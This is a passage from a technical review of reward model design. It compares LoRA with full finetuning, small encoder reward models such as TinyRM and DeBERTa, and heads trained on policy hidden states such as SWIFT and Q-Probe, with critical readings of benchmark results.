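A low rank is also an unlikely cause, since rank 1 was nearly enough for PaLM 2 S. The datasets differ more in size. Zhang and colleagues used a human-labelled set of only about 10,000 pairs, while the smallest preference dataset in Google's study has 42,000. But LoRA can still help with a small dataset, since it beat a frozen backbone by 3.9 points with just 8,000 pairs in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

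However, a low learning rate does more harm when there are few pairs. At 64 pairs per batch, 10,000 pairs give about 156 steps. At a learning rate of 0.00001, which suits full finetuning, each entry of B could move by at most 0.0016, so the adapter would hardly change the model. At 0.0002, each entry could move 20 times as far. A learning rate carried over from full finetuning would be the simplest explanation, though the paper doesn't give enough detail to confirm it.

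The backbone may have contributed too. A low-rank adapter depends on useful features the model already has, and first-generation Llama was weaker than its successors. Ahrabian and colleagues found that reward models built on newer 7B backbones scored up to 11 points higher than those built on older ones.

### A controlled test on safety classifiers

If the learning rate can decide such a comparison, researchers need to tune it equally carefully for both methods. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) did this for classifiers that label a prompt as safe or unsafe. These classifiers aren't reward models, and they learn from single labelled prompts instead of preference pairs. But a classification head on a transformer closely resembles a scalar head, and many reward models also train on yes-or-no labels.

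The study used a matched encoder and decoder, each with about 400 million parameters. LoRA had 8.1 million weights, with rank 16 adapters on every linear layer. The decoder answered through a classification head, with a generated word, or with a generated word followed by a one-sentence reason. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on safe prompts and the accuracy on unsafe prompts. Each figure is the mean of 15 runs, or nine for the version with a reason.

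| Model and output | Learning rates | LoRA | Full finetuning | Lead of full finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, head | Standard | 82.6 | 84.6 | 2.1 |
| Decoder, head | Standard | 78.0 | 80.8 | 2.8 |
| Decoder, word | Standard | 78.7 | 81.3 | 2.7 |
| Decoder, word and reason | Standard | 82.7 | 82.6 | −0.1 |
| Encoder, head | Tuned | 84.4 | 84.1 | −0.4 |

The standard learning rates were 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full finetuning, following the rule that LoRA's rate should be ten times as high. At these rates, full finetuning led by two to three points in every version that didn't include a reason. Alderete and colleagues then tried six learning rates for each method on the encoder and used separate validation data to choose the best rate for each. With the tuned rates, the two methods were equivalent within the two-point margin they had set in advance.

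LoRA was much more sensitive to the learning rate than full finetuning. On the validation data, LoRA scored between 86.3 and 86.9 at an eighth to a half of its standard rate, 83.6 at the standard rate and 68.0 at five times that rate. Full finetuning scored 83.2 at five times its standard rate. Tuning also reduced the standard deviation between LoRA runs from 2.0 points at the standard rate to 0.65. With a deviation of 2.0 points, a single run could easily have shown LoRA ahead of full finetuning or four points behind. The gaps of one or two points in Google's study are therefore hard to interpret without repeated runs.

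LoRA collapsed at a learning rate of 0.001, which the TRL documentation suggests for reward models. Different scale factors partly explain this apparent conflict. Multiplying the scale, the rank and the learning rate gives a rough measure of how fast an adapter starts to learn. PEFT's default settings have rank 8 and a scale of 1, which gives 0.008 at a learning rate of 0.001. Alderete and colleagues used rank 16 and a scale of 16, which gives 0.013 at their best learning rate and 0.26 at 0.001. A learning rate from another project is therefore of little use without the rank and scale used with it.

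Whether the decoder used a head or generated a word made little difference to its score and didn't change the gap between LoRA and full finetuning. Training the decoder to give a reason after its verdict closed that gap, raising LoRA's score by 4.0 points and full finetuning's by 1.3. Because the reason comes after the verdict, it can't affect the answer and can help only during training. A fixed sentence of the same length didn't help, while reasons written for other prompts kept roughly half of the gain. Poor tuning may account for some of LoRA's improvement, because LoRA without a reason scored 1.7 points higher at half the learning rate. GRM also adds text prediction to the training of LoRA reward models, so some of its benefit may have a similar source.

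### Rank and the amount of data

A preference label contains very little information, which may be why rank had so little effect in Google's study. Thinking Machines makes a similar argument for reinforcement learning, where each episode provides roughly one bit and ranks from 1 to 32 are enough. For supervised finetuning on large text datasets, it recommends rank 256 because the model learns from every token.

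A preference label contains at most one bit, since it only records which of two responses is better. A dataset of 100,000 pairs therefore has at most 100,000 bits of labels, while rank-1 adapters on all of Llama 3.1 8B's matrices have 2.6 million weights, or 26 for each bit. With the 26 million pairs of Skywork-Reward-V2, the labels could contain ten times as many bits as rank-1 adapters have weights, so a higher rank would be a sensible precaution. This comparison is only a rough guide, because it doesn't show whether training will find a good solution.

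Training on long answers can use up an adapter's capacity much faster than training on preference labels. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, trained adapters to write clinical notes of about 1,000 tokens. Ranks 1 and 4 fell behind full finetuning at 30,000 examples, while rank 8 and above kept up. In Google's study, rank 4 was the best LoRA setting on the preference dataset SHP, even though there were more than ten times as many examples.

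With very little data, a high rank can be harmful. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) trained a model that turns opinions into vectors, so that people's vectors lie close to those of the statements they agree with. The model uses the Bradley–Terry loss, though it isn't a reward model. Each training example has an opinion, a rewording of it, and a statement that takes the opposite view in similar words. The model has to place the opinion closer to the rewording than to the opposing statement. Training used only 750 of these triplets and 46 steps. The researchers then tested whether the model could predict which statements people preferred in 11 online deliberations.

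| Rank | Untrained | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 65.2 | 67.6 | 68.3 | 68.7 | 67.1 | 63.8 |

Accuracy peaks at rank 16, and at rank 64 it is lower than without training. Each rank had only one run, but five runs at the chosen settings had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so the drop of 4.9 points is probably real.

Blair and colleagues attribute the drop to excess capacity. They argue that the adapter has more weights than 750 triplets can determine and overwrites useful parts of the original model. But they set α to three times the rank and kept the learning rate fixed, so the rank-64 adapter also started learning about four times as fast as the rank-16 one. Speed matters because the matching opinion always uses different words, so a model that trains for too long learns to prefer different wording for its own sake. The researchers stop training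 early to avoid this, but a faster adapter would reach that stage sooner. Repeating the test with α fixed at 48, its value at rank 16, would help separate the two explanations.

A rank of 4 to 16 is a reasonable starting point for a few thousand pairs or fewer. When trying other ranks, the developer should either keep α constant or search for a new learning rate each time.

### Equal accuracy with different weights

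*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that LoRA came close to full finetuning in accuracy on six text classification tasks but changed the model's weights differently. The paper compared the weight matrices using singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into separate directions and shows how strongly the matrix acts along each one. LoRA added strong new directions that were almost orthogonal to those of the pretrained model. Shuttleworth and colleagues link these directions to forgetting, in which the model gets worse at things it could do before.

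For a reward model, forgetting could reduce accuracy on unfamiliar prompts and responses. Google's study measured accuracy only on data from the same sources as the training data, so it doesn't test this, and Sidahmed and colleagues call generalisation an open question. Alderete and colleagues tested their safety classifiers on other sources too. At the standard learning rates, the fully finetuned encoder led LoRA by 2.1 points on familiar data, 3.3 points on real chat prompts and 5.8 points on synthetic prompts that include disguised harmful requests. The high learning rate may have caused much of this, as it did on familiar data. A developer who chooses LoRA's learning rate using only held-out pairs from the training source could miss such a loss, so the search should include pairs from at least one other source.

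## How good can a small separate encoder be?

LoRA reduces the resources needed to train an 8B reward model but not those needed to run it. An encoder with 400 million parameters takes about a nineteenth as much computation to run. It can store much less knowledge, but it processes text in a way that suits judging.

### Attention in both directions

Suppose a response begins with "The answer is 42" and then works through a calculation that gives 41. A decoder computes the hidden state at "42" from the prompt and the words before it, so that state can't reflect the calculation. Later tokens can attend back to "42", but the scalar head uses only the last token's hidden state, so any sign of the contradiction has to reach that token. In an encoder, "42" can attend to the calculation from the first layer on, and later layers can build on the result. The prompt's hidden states can also depend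 on the response, which is impossible in a decoder.

In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained matched pairs of encoders and decoders with 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair have the same dimensions and learned from the same text, up to 2 trillion tokens. They differ only in attention and training task. The encoders restored hidden words, and the decoders predicted the next word.

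MNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The 400M encoder scored 91.3% on it and the 400M decoder 88.2%. Even the 150M encoder beat that decoder, with 89.2%. Among the safety classifiers in the LoRA comparison, the encoder was about four points ahead of a decoder of the same size.

Giving a finished decoder attention in both directions doesn't bring the same benefit. Weller and colleagues converted their decoders this way and trained them to restore hidden words for another 50 billion tokens. The converted decoders hardly improved on MNLI, where the 400M encoder still beat a converted 1B decoder. On a search task, the converted 400M decoder nearly matched the encoder of the same size, scoring 41.4 against 42.2. Another group had found that converted decoders do better in nearly all cases, but its models had learned from only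 100 billion tokens. Weller and colleagues suspect that decoders have an advantage when data is scarce, because they learn from every token while an encoder learns only from the hidden ones, which made up 30% of the text for most of this training.

### What 400 million parameters can hold

The two sentences in an MNLI example contain all the facts a model needs, but a reward model often needs facts that are in neither the prompt nor the response, such as the year of a treaty. When Weller and colleagues asked their decoders trivia questions without any reference text, the 150M model answered 11.2% correctly, the 400M model 18.3% and the 1B model 29.3%. The encoders did much worse, although they are poorly suited to filling in an answer word by word. A scorer only has to recognise a right answer, which is easier than producing one. Still, factuality was one of the abilities that improved most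 with size in Skywork-Reward-V2.

Pretraining data also matters. DeBERTa-v3 was trained on about 160 GB of text, roughly 40 billion tokens, mostly from books, news, web pages and Wikipedia. ModernBERT was trained on 2 trillion tokens, including code. A reward model built on DeBERTa-v3 therefore has to learn about programming mostly from preference pairs.

Context length is the other limit. DeBERTa-v3 was pretrained on texts of up to 512 tokens, and ModernBERT on up to 8,192. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) measured the texts in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of 169,000 preference pairs. The preferred texts average 956 characters (about 240 tokens), which fits in DeBERTa's window, but the longest has 10,991 characters (about 2,700 tokens), which is far too long. A pairwise model has less room for each response because the prompt and both responses share the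 window. After a 100-token prompt, DeBERTa has about 200 tokens left for each response. ModernBERT has about 4,000, which is plenty for chat but can be too little for a long chain of reasoning.

### Encoder reward models before ModernBERT

OpenAssistant, an open-source project to build a chat assistant, released one of the first widely used encoder reward models in early 2023. The model is DeBERTa-v3-large with a scalar head. PairRM came out later that year as part of LLM-Blender, a system that collects answers from several language models, ranks them and merges the best. PairRM is also a small encoder, but it reads the prompt together with two answers and predicts which is better.

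Lambert and colleagues tested both on RewardBench. The table breaks down their accuracy on the Chat section and adds a decoder reward model that OpenAssistant built on Pythia 1.4B.

| Subset of Chat | Pairs | OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | PairRM | OpenAssistant, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval Easy | 100 | 99.0 | 96.0 | 95.0 |
| AlpacaEval Length | 95 | 41.1 | 75.8 | 78.9 |
| AlpacaEval Hard | 95 | 96.8 | 97.9 | 93.7 |
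| MT Bench Easy | 28 | 100.0 | 92.9 | 85.7 |
| MT Bench Medium | 40 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 85.0 |
| All | 358 | 83.2 | 90.2 | 88.5 |

The DeBERTa model gets all but about four of the 263 pairs outside AlpacaEval Length right, more than the decoder with three times as many parameters. On AlpacaEval Length, it does no better than guessing. If that subset removes the usual difference in length between good and bad answers, as its name suggests, the model probably relied on length in the other subsets. PairRM scores much higher on AlpacaEval Length, which shows that a small encoder can do better. Better-PairRM, an outside developer's reworked version, reached 95.5% on the whole section, about the same as GPT-4 as a judge (95.3%). But this section contains the easiest comparisons in the benchmark.

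In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) studied whether it matters if annotators rate responses one at a time or rank them in pairs. Their policy was Alpaca 7B, an early instruction-following version of Llama, and their main reward model was the same network with LoRA adapters. To check that their findings didn't depend on this reward model, they repeated the experiment with RoBERTa-large, an encoder with about 355 million parameters, in place of the 7B decoder.

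GPT-3.5 supplied 46,500 rankings, but it rated nearly half of the pairs as equal. Removing those ties and setting aside 30% for validation leaves roughly 17,000 pairs for training. The RoBERTa reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new instructions, and GPT-3.5 compared its picks with answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The win rate was 36.9% for a single Alpaca response and 47.3% for RoBERTa's pick. When GPT-3.5 rated the responses one at a time instead, a RoBERTa model trained on ratings raised the win rate from 41.9% to 47.7%.

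Bansal and colleagues report the 7B reward model's win rates separately for three sources of instructions, which cover 397 of the 553 instructions. Averaged over those, its win rate is 51.7% with rankings, which would put it 4.4 points ahead of RoBERTa, and 46.5% with ratings, which would put it 1.2 points behind. The standard errors are above two points and the instructions are not quite the same, so these differences don't establish which model is better. RoBERTa was also tested on an easy version of the task, since the responses had at most 200 tokens and the judge was the same model that had written the training labels.

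### TinyRM: three training formats

Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, built reward models called TinyRM on the two sizes of ModernBERT, with 150 and 400 million parameters. Pan tried three ways of turning the encoder into a reward model:

- The conventional format puts a classification head on the hidden state of the classification token, or on the mean of all hidden states.
- The token format labels every token in a chosen response as good and every token in a rejected response as bad, so that each response provides many training signals instead of one.
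- The fill-in-the-mask format shows the model an instruction, both responses and the sentence "The better option is choice", followed by a hidden word. The model has to restore the word, which is 0 or 1.

Filling in the mask worked much better than the other two, though Pan gives no scores for them. The token format is weak when two programs differ by a single bug, because nearly all their tokens are the same, and the training data labels those tokens good in one program and bad in the other.

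The fill-in-the-mask format keeps the output layer that ModernBERT used in pretraining. If u₀ and u₁ are that layer's weight vectors for the words "0" and "1", and h is the hidden state at the hidden word, the model's preference for the second response is

$$P(1) = \sigma\big((u_1 - u_0) \cdot h\big)$$

leaving out constant terms and all other words. The difference u₁ − u₀ does the job of the scalar head's vector w, but pretraining has already shaped it. Training therefore avoids the random starting head that causes feature distortion. The format also lets the model see both responses at once. Pan doesn't report whether the conventional format showed the model both responses, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the output layer and how much from the direct comparison.

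### TinyRM: adapters, frozen layers and results

Pan trained separate specialists for chat, reasoning and safety. The chat specialist learned from 183,000 preference pairs, mostly from HH-RLHF. The reasoning specialist learned from 55,000 pairs and the safety specialist from 42,000. Each made one pass over its data in batches of 256.

The reasoning specialists used DoRA, a variant of LoRA that treats the length and the direction of each column of a weight matrix separately:

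$$W' = m \cdot \frac{W + BA}{\lVert W + BA \rVert}$$

The division scales every column to length 1 and the trainable vector m then sets the lengths, so the low-rank product BA can change only the directions. Pan used rank 128 and reports significantly better reasoning results with DoRA than with full finetuning, but gives no figures. After training, the developer can merge the result into W, as with LoRA, so DoRA doesn't slow down scoring.

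Pan also froze some of the lower layers to preserve general language features. The best number of frozen layers followed no clear pattern. For chat it was 26 of 28 in the large model and 2 of 22 in the small one, and for reasoning it was 12 and 17. The large chat specialist came close to the frozen-backbone design, since its two unfrozen layers have about 25 million weights.

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench. Pan merged the Chat and Chat Hard sections into one and left out Prior Sets. The last column is the plain average of the other three.

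| Model | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyRM, three specialists | 400M each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| TinyRM, three specialists | 150M each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| TinyRM, one model for all domains | 400M | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 400M | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 | 64.9 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM | 70B | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

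The 82.8% for OpenAssistant's model is hard to believe as a merged Chat and Chat Hard score. Lambert and colleagues measured 83.2% for the model on Chat alone, so it would need about 82.5% on Chat Hard, where the best of the top 20 open models in their paper reached 76.8%. If the 82.8% refers to Chat alone and the model performed at chance on Chat Hard, its merged score would be about 65% and its overall score about 59%.

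The DeBERTa model's 38.5% in Reasoning is also odd, because random guessing would give 50%. Half of that score comes from code and half from mathematics. In each mathematics pair, a human wrote the correct answer and a language model wrote the wrong one. If the DeBERTa model's accuracy on code was 50%, its accuracy on mathematics was only 27%. It may have scored the language model's style higher than the human's.

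### Does TinyRM match a model 175 times larger?

Pan writes that TinyRM rivals models over 175 times larger on reasoning and safety. The scores support this for reasoning, where the 400M specialist leads the 70B model by 0.6 points, less than one standard error. In Safety it trails by 3.5 points, about three standard errors, and in Chat by 10.9. Extra training on ordinary conversations raised its Chat score to 83.9%, still almost six points behind. The plain average also understates the overall gap, because it merges Chat and Chat Hard, which RewardBench normally counts as two sections. Counting the merged score twice would widen the gap from 4.6 points to about 6.

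The two models also did different tasks. TinyRM took both responses as input together, while the standard RewardBench procedure scores each one alone, as Pan acknowledges. Having both helps most when the responses are nearly identical. About two thirds of the Reasoning pairs contain a correct program and a version with a bug. A model given both programs can find the line that differs and judge only that line, while a model that scores one program at a time has to find the bug without a comparison.

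Comparing two 8B Llama 3 models in Lambert and colleagues' results gives an idea of how much reading responses in pairs can help. One model reads them in pairs, while the other, FsfairX, scores each separately. The pairwise model leads by 8.3 points in Reasoning but by only 1.9 in Safety and 0.7 in Chat Hard, and it trails by 1.1 in Chat. Other differences in training may explain some of these gaps. If TinyRM gained as much from reading pairs, a pointwise version would score around 83% in Reasoning.

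The specialists have another advantage on RewardBench, because its sections can be used to choose the right specialist for each prompt. In practice, a developer would need a second model to sort the prompts, and some prompts, such as a request for malicious code, belong to two domains. A single 400M model avoids this problem but scores 10.8 points lower than the 400M specialists and 2.8 points lower than the 150M ones. Averaging the specialists' weights didn't produce a good general model either.

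The drop may make covering all domains with one encoder look harder than it is. Chat made up 65% of the combined training pairs and reasoning only 20%, and the single model didn't use DoRA, which Pan credits for the strong reasoning results. Still, for a developer who wants one reward model, comparing 75.6% with 91.0% is fairer.

Pan used an automated search to choose the learning rate, adapter rank, number of frozen layers and wording of the instruction, but doesn't say which data the search used to compare settings. If it used RewardBench itself, the published scores are too high. If a search tries 20 equally good settings whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best will score almost two points above the average. The erratic numbers of frozen layers would be consistent with a search that partly followed noise. Pan did remove a more serious source of error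 by using a version of the Skywork data without the pairs that overlap with RewardBench.

### The cost of comparing responses in pairs

TinyRM returns a preference between two responses, so best-of-N sampling takes more compute than with a pointwise model. With 16 responses, a pointwise model computes 16 scores. A pairwise model that compares every response with every other needs 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 comparisons, each covering two responses instead of one. The order of the two responses can also affect the result, and checking both orders doubles the number of comparisons to 240.

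A knockout tournament needs far fewer comparisons. Each one eliminates one response, so narrowing 16 responses to one takes 15 comparisons. The table assumes a 100-token prompt and 400-token responses, and counts two operations per weight per token.

| Method for 16 responses | Passes | Tokens | Trillion operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400M encoder, pointwise | 16 | 8,000 | 6 |
| 400M encoder, knockout | 15 | 13,500 | 11 |
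| 400M encoder, all pairs | 120 | 108,000 | 86 |
| 400M encoder, all pairs in both orders | 240 | 216,000 | 173 |
| 0.6B decoder, pointwise | 16 | 8,000 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B backbone, pointwise | 16 | 8,000 | 120 |

Comparing all pairs of responses removes most of the encoder's computational advantage over the 8B model, and comparing each pair in both orders removes all of it. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of responses, so with 22 or more responses the encoder needs more computation than the 8B model even if it compares each pair in only one order.

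A knockout restores the saving, but a response is eliminated after one loss. Suppose one of 16 responses is the best, the other 15 are equally good, and the model picks the best one in 90% of its comparisons. The best response has to win four times in a row, and the probability of that is 0.9⁴, or 66%. If the model instead compares all pairs and picks the response with the most wins, one lost comparison rarely matters, and the best response wins about 95% of the time. Both figures assume independent mistakes. In practice, a model that underrates the best response in one comparison is likely to do so in others, so comparing all pairs helps less than this.

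The knockout also produces only a winner, but rejection sampling that keeps the best four responses needs a ranking, and GRPO needs a number for each response. The developer could compare every pair and use each response's number of wins as its reward, which takes 28 comparisons for a group of eight. Comparing each response with one fixed reference answer takes one pass per response, but it can't distinguish between responses that are all clearly better than the reference.

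### Small decoders as the alternative

A small decoder with a scalar head avoids these drawbacks. In the table, a pointwise decoder with 600M parameters needs slightly less computation than a knockout tournament with the 400M encoder.

The available accuracy figures don't show whether small encoders or small decoders make better reward models. The reward models that Ahrabian and colleagues built on Qwen decoders with about half a billion parameters scored 59 to 63 on RewardBench, compared with 75.6 for TinyRM's single model. But those decoders scored each response alone and were trained on the small HelpSteer2 dataset, while TinyRM took both responses as input and was trained on 279,000 pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2's 0.6B decoder was trained on 26 million pairs, but its score is on RewardBench 2, and Pan reports no results for TinyRM on that benchmark. Training ModernBERT on the same 26 million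 pairs with a pointwise head would allow a direct comparison.

Small decoders also have the practical advantage of belonging to families that include larger models. If a 0.6B reward model lacks the knowledge the task requires, the developer can train the 4B or 8B model from the same family on the same data with almost the same code. Encoders rarely exceed a billion parameters. Weller and colleagues' largest has 1 billion, and they attribute the lead of converted decoders in search and classification rankings to the lack of large encoders.

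### A DeBERTa reward model in 2026

Oprea and Bâra compared encoders and decoders on the 8,550 test pairs of HH-RLHF. They trained ten existing models, some of them already reward models, with LoRA and the Bradley–Terry loss. They then trained versions that also received four measurements of each response: its length, a toxicity score, whether it was a refusal, and how similar its meaning was to the prompt's. The table gives pairwise accuracy for seven of the ten models.

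| Starting model | Type | Parameters | Text only | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant reward model, DeBERTa | Encoder | 435M | 72 | 83 |
| Starling reward model | Decoder | 7B | 70 | 79 |
| OpenAssistant reward model, Pythia | Decoder | 6.9B | 69 | 78 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base, tuned on sentence inference | Encoder | 86M | 68 | 76 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | Encoder | 86M | 66 | 74 |
| GPT-2 reward model for helpfulness | Decoder | 774M | 64 | 71 |
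| Pythia | Decoder | 70M | 60 | 68 |

On text alone, the 435M encoder does slightly better than decoders 16 times its size. This doesn't establish that it is the better reward model, because annotator disagreement limits accuracy on HH-RLHF to an estimated 60 to 70%. The three best models are all near or above that ceiling, so the test could show little advantage for a larger model. The small encoders also beat the 774M GPT-2 model, but GPT-2 dates from 2019 and its reward model was trained to score only helpfulness.

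The results with measurements call for more caution because an accuracy of 83% is far above what annotator disagreement should allow. Adding length alone raised the DeBERTa model's accuracy by three points, even though preferred texts are on average only 16 characters longer than rejected ones and most pairs differ very little in length. The toxicity score added six points. The measurements helped the 7B models almost as much, which weakens the explanation that they supply knowledge a small encoder lacks. An evaluation error could also explain such large and uniform gains, for instance if the measurements revealed the label. Until another group repeats the experiment, 72% is the safer estimate for a DeBERTa reward model on HH-RLHF.

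## Can a reward model reuse a model that is already running?

A separate reward model, even a small encoder, has to process each response from the beginning. The policy already computed a hidden state for every token at every layer while writing the response, but the reward model doesn't use these states. Developers can avoid this kind of duplicate work in four ways, which differ in what they save.

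| What the developer reuses | What this saves | What still has to run |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's hidden states, read by a new head | The separate reward model and its scoring pass | Only the head |
| The policy's base weights, with other adapters | Memory for extra copies of the model | A scoring pass for each response |
| A finished reward model, with a new head | Most of the training | The whole reward model |
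| Hidden states saved on disk | Repeated passes over the same texts | The backbone, once for each new response |

### SWIFT: a linear head on the policy's hidden states

In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) first tested whether a model's hidden states differ between its correct and incorrect solutions. They ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 3,000 instances from MATH, a set of competition problems. For each layer, they averaged the hidden states over all tokens of a solution, compressed the average to 50 numbers and fitted a linear classifier. Each layer's classifier was right about 80% of the time on held-out solutions. The model solves about 47% of such problems, so always guessing "incorrect" would be right about 53% of the time.

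Some of that 80% may come from recognising hard problems. A classifier could predict many outcomes from problem difficulty alone, but it couldn't then distinguish good and bad solutions to the same problem, which best-of-N sampling requires.

The reward model that Guo and colleagues built on this finding is called SWIFT. For each token t of the response, it joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector h_t and computes two numbers, a reward r_t and a weight g_t between 0 and 1:

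$$r_t = w_r \cdot h_t + b_r, \qquad g_t = \sigma(w_g \cdot h_t + b_g), \qquad R = \frac{\sum_t g_t\, r_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

The score R is a weighted average of the token rewards. A two-token response with rewards of 2 and −1 and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would score 1.7. In the examples that Guo and colleagues inspected, numerals, mathematical symbols and words such as "answer" had some of the largest effects on the score.

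For Llama 3.1 8B, h_t has 33 × 4,096 = 135,168 entries, from the 32 layers and the token lookup. The two weight vectors hold about 270,000 numbers, 0.004% as many as an 8B reward model. The system can compute r_t and g_t while the policy generates text and keep only the two running sums. This takes about 540,000 operations per token, compared with 15 billion for a separate 8B model. The practical obstacle is getting access to the hidden states from the software running the policy.

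Guo and colleagues trained a separate SWIFT model for each combination of dataset and policy, using three policies (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B). Each training set had 6,000 questions with eight sampled solutions per question. A program marked each solution right or wrong, and SWIFT was trained on these labels with binary cross-entropy loss. They compared SWIFT with six ready-made reward models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, and with a version of one of them, EurusRM-7B, that was trained further on the same solutions. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly in best-of-N sampling, averaged over the three policies and over N = 4, 16 and 64.

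| Dataset | Best ready-made model | EurusRM-7B, trained further | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 52.9 | 51.1 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 70.2 | 67.9 | 72.8 |
| Imbue (understanding code) | 62.4 | 63.7 | 71.7 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 73.8 | 77.8 | 80.8 |
| CoinFlip (tracking a coin) | 72.0 | 93.2 | 93.3 |

On MATH, Llama 3.1 8B gets 47.2% right with a single answer. Choosing among 64 answers raises this to 62.6% with SWIFT and 53.4% with the earlier Skywork 8B reward model. With 500 test questions, each score has a standard error of up to about two points, so SWIFT's leads on MATH and code are probably real, but its lead over the retrained EurusRM on GSM8K may be noise.

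The ready-made models are general scorers, whereas each SWIFT head was trained on data from the same policy and dataset used to test it. EurusRM-7B with further training is a fairer comparison. Guo and colleagues trained it with rank-4 LoRA at a learning rate of 0.00001, which is low for LoRA, though a batch size of 1 gave it many updates. The extra training raised its score by 12.9 points on code but by only 0.1 on MATH, which was already in its original training data. A better-tuned LoRA run might narrow the gap. The main comparison also omits majority voting, which takes the most common final answer and needs no reward model.

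SWIFT works about as well with only some of the layers. Using layers 16, 24, 28 and 32 of Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 74.5% on the three mathematics datasets, compared with 74.6% for the full version.

### Q-Probe: 4,096 weights and 48 samples

Li, Jelassi and colleagues (2024), in *Q-Probe*, used an even smaller head on Code Llama 7B, a language model for programming. It is a single linear layer with 4,096 weights that reads the hidden state at layer 26. The policy writes 48 programs for each prompt, the head gives each one a score Q, and the system draws one program at random with probability

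$$P(i) = \frac{e^{Q_i/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{Q_j/\beta}}$$

With β = 0.1, three programs scoring 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 are chosen with probabilities of roughly 70%, 26% and 4%. Li, Jelassi and colleagues prove that as the number of samples grows, this procedure approaches the policy that maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the original policy. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and many RLHF runs use the same penalty. So a head and enough samples can approximate the result of reinforcement learning without changing the policy.

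The training data came from 464 programming problems in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with test cases. The head learned best from a loss that raises P(i) for programs that pass their tests, relative to other programs for the same problem. Heads trained with squared error or cross-entropy, which treat each program on its own, partly learned which problems were hard. This supports the suspicion about the 80% accuracy in the SWIFT test. But Guo and colleagues found that cross-entropy worked best on average for SWIFT, better than even a Bradley–Terry loss, so the best loss seems to depend on the setting.

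The table shows the percentage of test problems solved on MBPP and on HumanEval, a similar benchmark that was not used for training.

| Method | Programs per problem | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 1 | 29 | 24 |
| Most likely token at each step | 1 | 38 | 30 |
| Policy finetuned with LoRA on successful programs | 1 | 42 | 32 |
| LoRA reward model chooses | 48 | 34 | 26 |
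| Head chooses, cross-entropy loss | 48 | 40 | 32 |
| Head chooses, loss comparing programs | 48 | 46 | 34 |
| Same, with five worked examples in the prompt | 48 | 52 | 39 |
| Perfect choice | 48 | 76 | 77 |

The best head beats the LoRA reward model by 12 points on MBPP. Half of that lead remains when the head is trained with cross-entropy, so the choice of loss probably accounts for much of the rest. With so few training problems, the LoRA model may overfit because it can change the whole backbone, while a head with 4,096 weights is less able to. The head reached about 40% on MBPP with only 50 training problems.

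It is less clear whether the method is worth the compute. The head trains in seconds and LoRA in hours, but the policy then has to write 48 programs for every prompt. With cross-entropy, those 48 programs bring only two points more than a single program written with the most likely token at each step, compared with eight points more with the comparative loss.

Li, Jelassi and colleagues also trained a head on human preferences, using 40,067 pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss. The policy was a first-generation Llama 7B, and GPT-4 compared its responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. Using the head to pick the best of 48 samples raised the win rate from 37.9% to 50.1%. Finetuning the policy with DPO gave 45.0%, and KTO, a method that learns from responses labelled good or bad, gave 51.5%. Using the head with the KTO policy gave 55.0%. Without the head, the finetuned policies generated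 only one response per prompt, so the comparison reflects the value of drawing 48 samples more than the quality of the head.

In that experiment, the head stopped improving after about a fifth of the 200,336 available pairs, and heads with hidden layers overfitted. The frozen Gemma model also plateaued early on human preferences. SWIFT and Q-Probe do better against tuned models mainly on tasks with checkable answers. A policy's hidden states may clearly indicate whether its own calculation or program is wrong, but contain less information about which of two acceptable answers a person would prefer. The tuned models in these tests were also weaker, as one was trained with a low learning rate and the other on very few problems.

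Both methods have versions for policies whose hidden states are unavailable. SWIFT can use the policy's logits, the scores for each possible next token, instead, but its average on MATH then falls from 57.5% to 52.8%. Li, Jelassi and colleagues scored programs from GPT-3.5 using hidden states from Code Llama 70B, which raised accuracy on MBPP from 65% to 69%. That version no longer saves compute, because a second and possibly larger model has to process every program.

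### Hydra-RLHF: one set of weights for four roles

Reinforcement learning with PPO normally keeps four networks in memory:

- the policy
- the reference model, a frozen copy of the original policy, which keeps the new policy from drifting too far
- the reward model
- the value function, which starts as a copy of the reward model

*Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023), a study from Microsoft, reduces the four models used in PPO to one set of base weights. Ordinary PPO with LoRA still loads four copies of a 7B model, two of which have adapters. But switching off the policy's adapters recovers the reference model, and switching off the value function's adapters recovers the reward model. This step leaves two copies, saves about 20% of the memory and performs as well as ordinary LoRA PPO.

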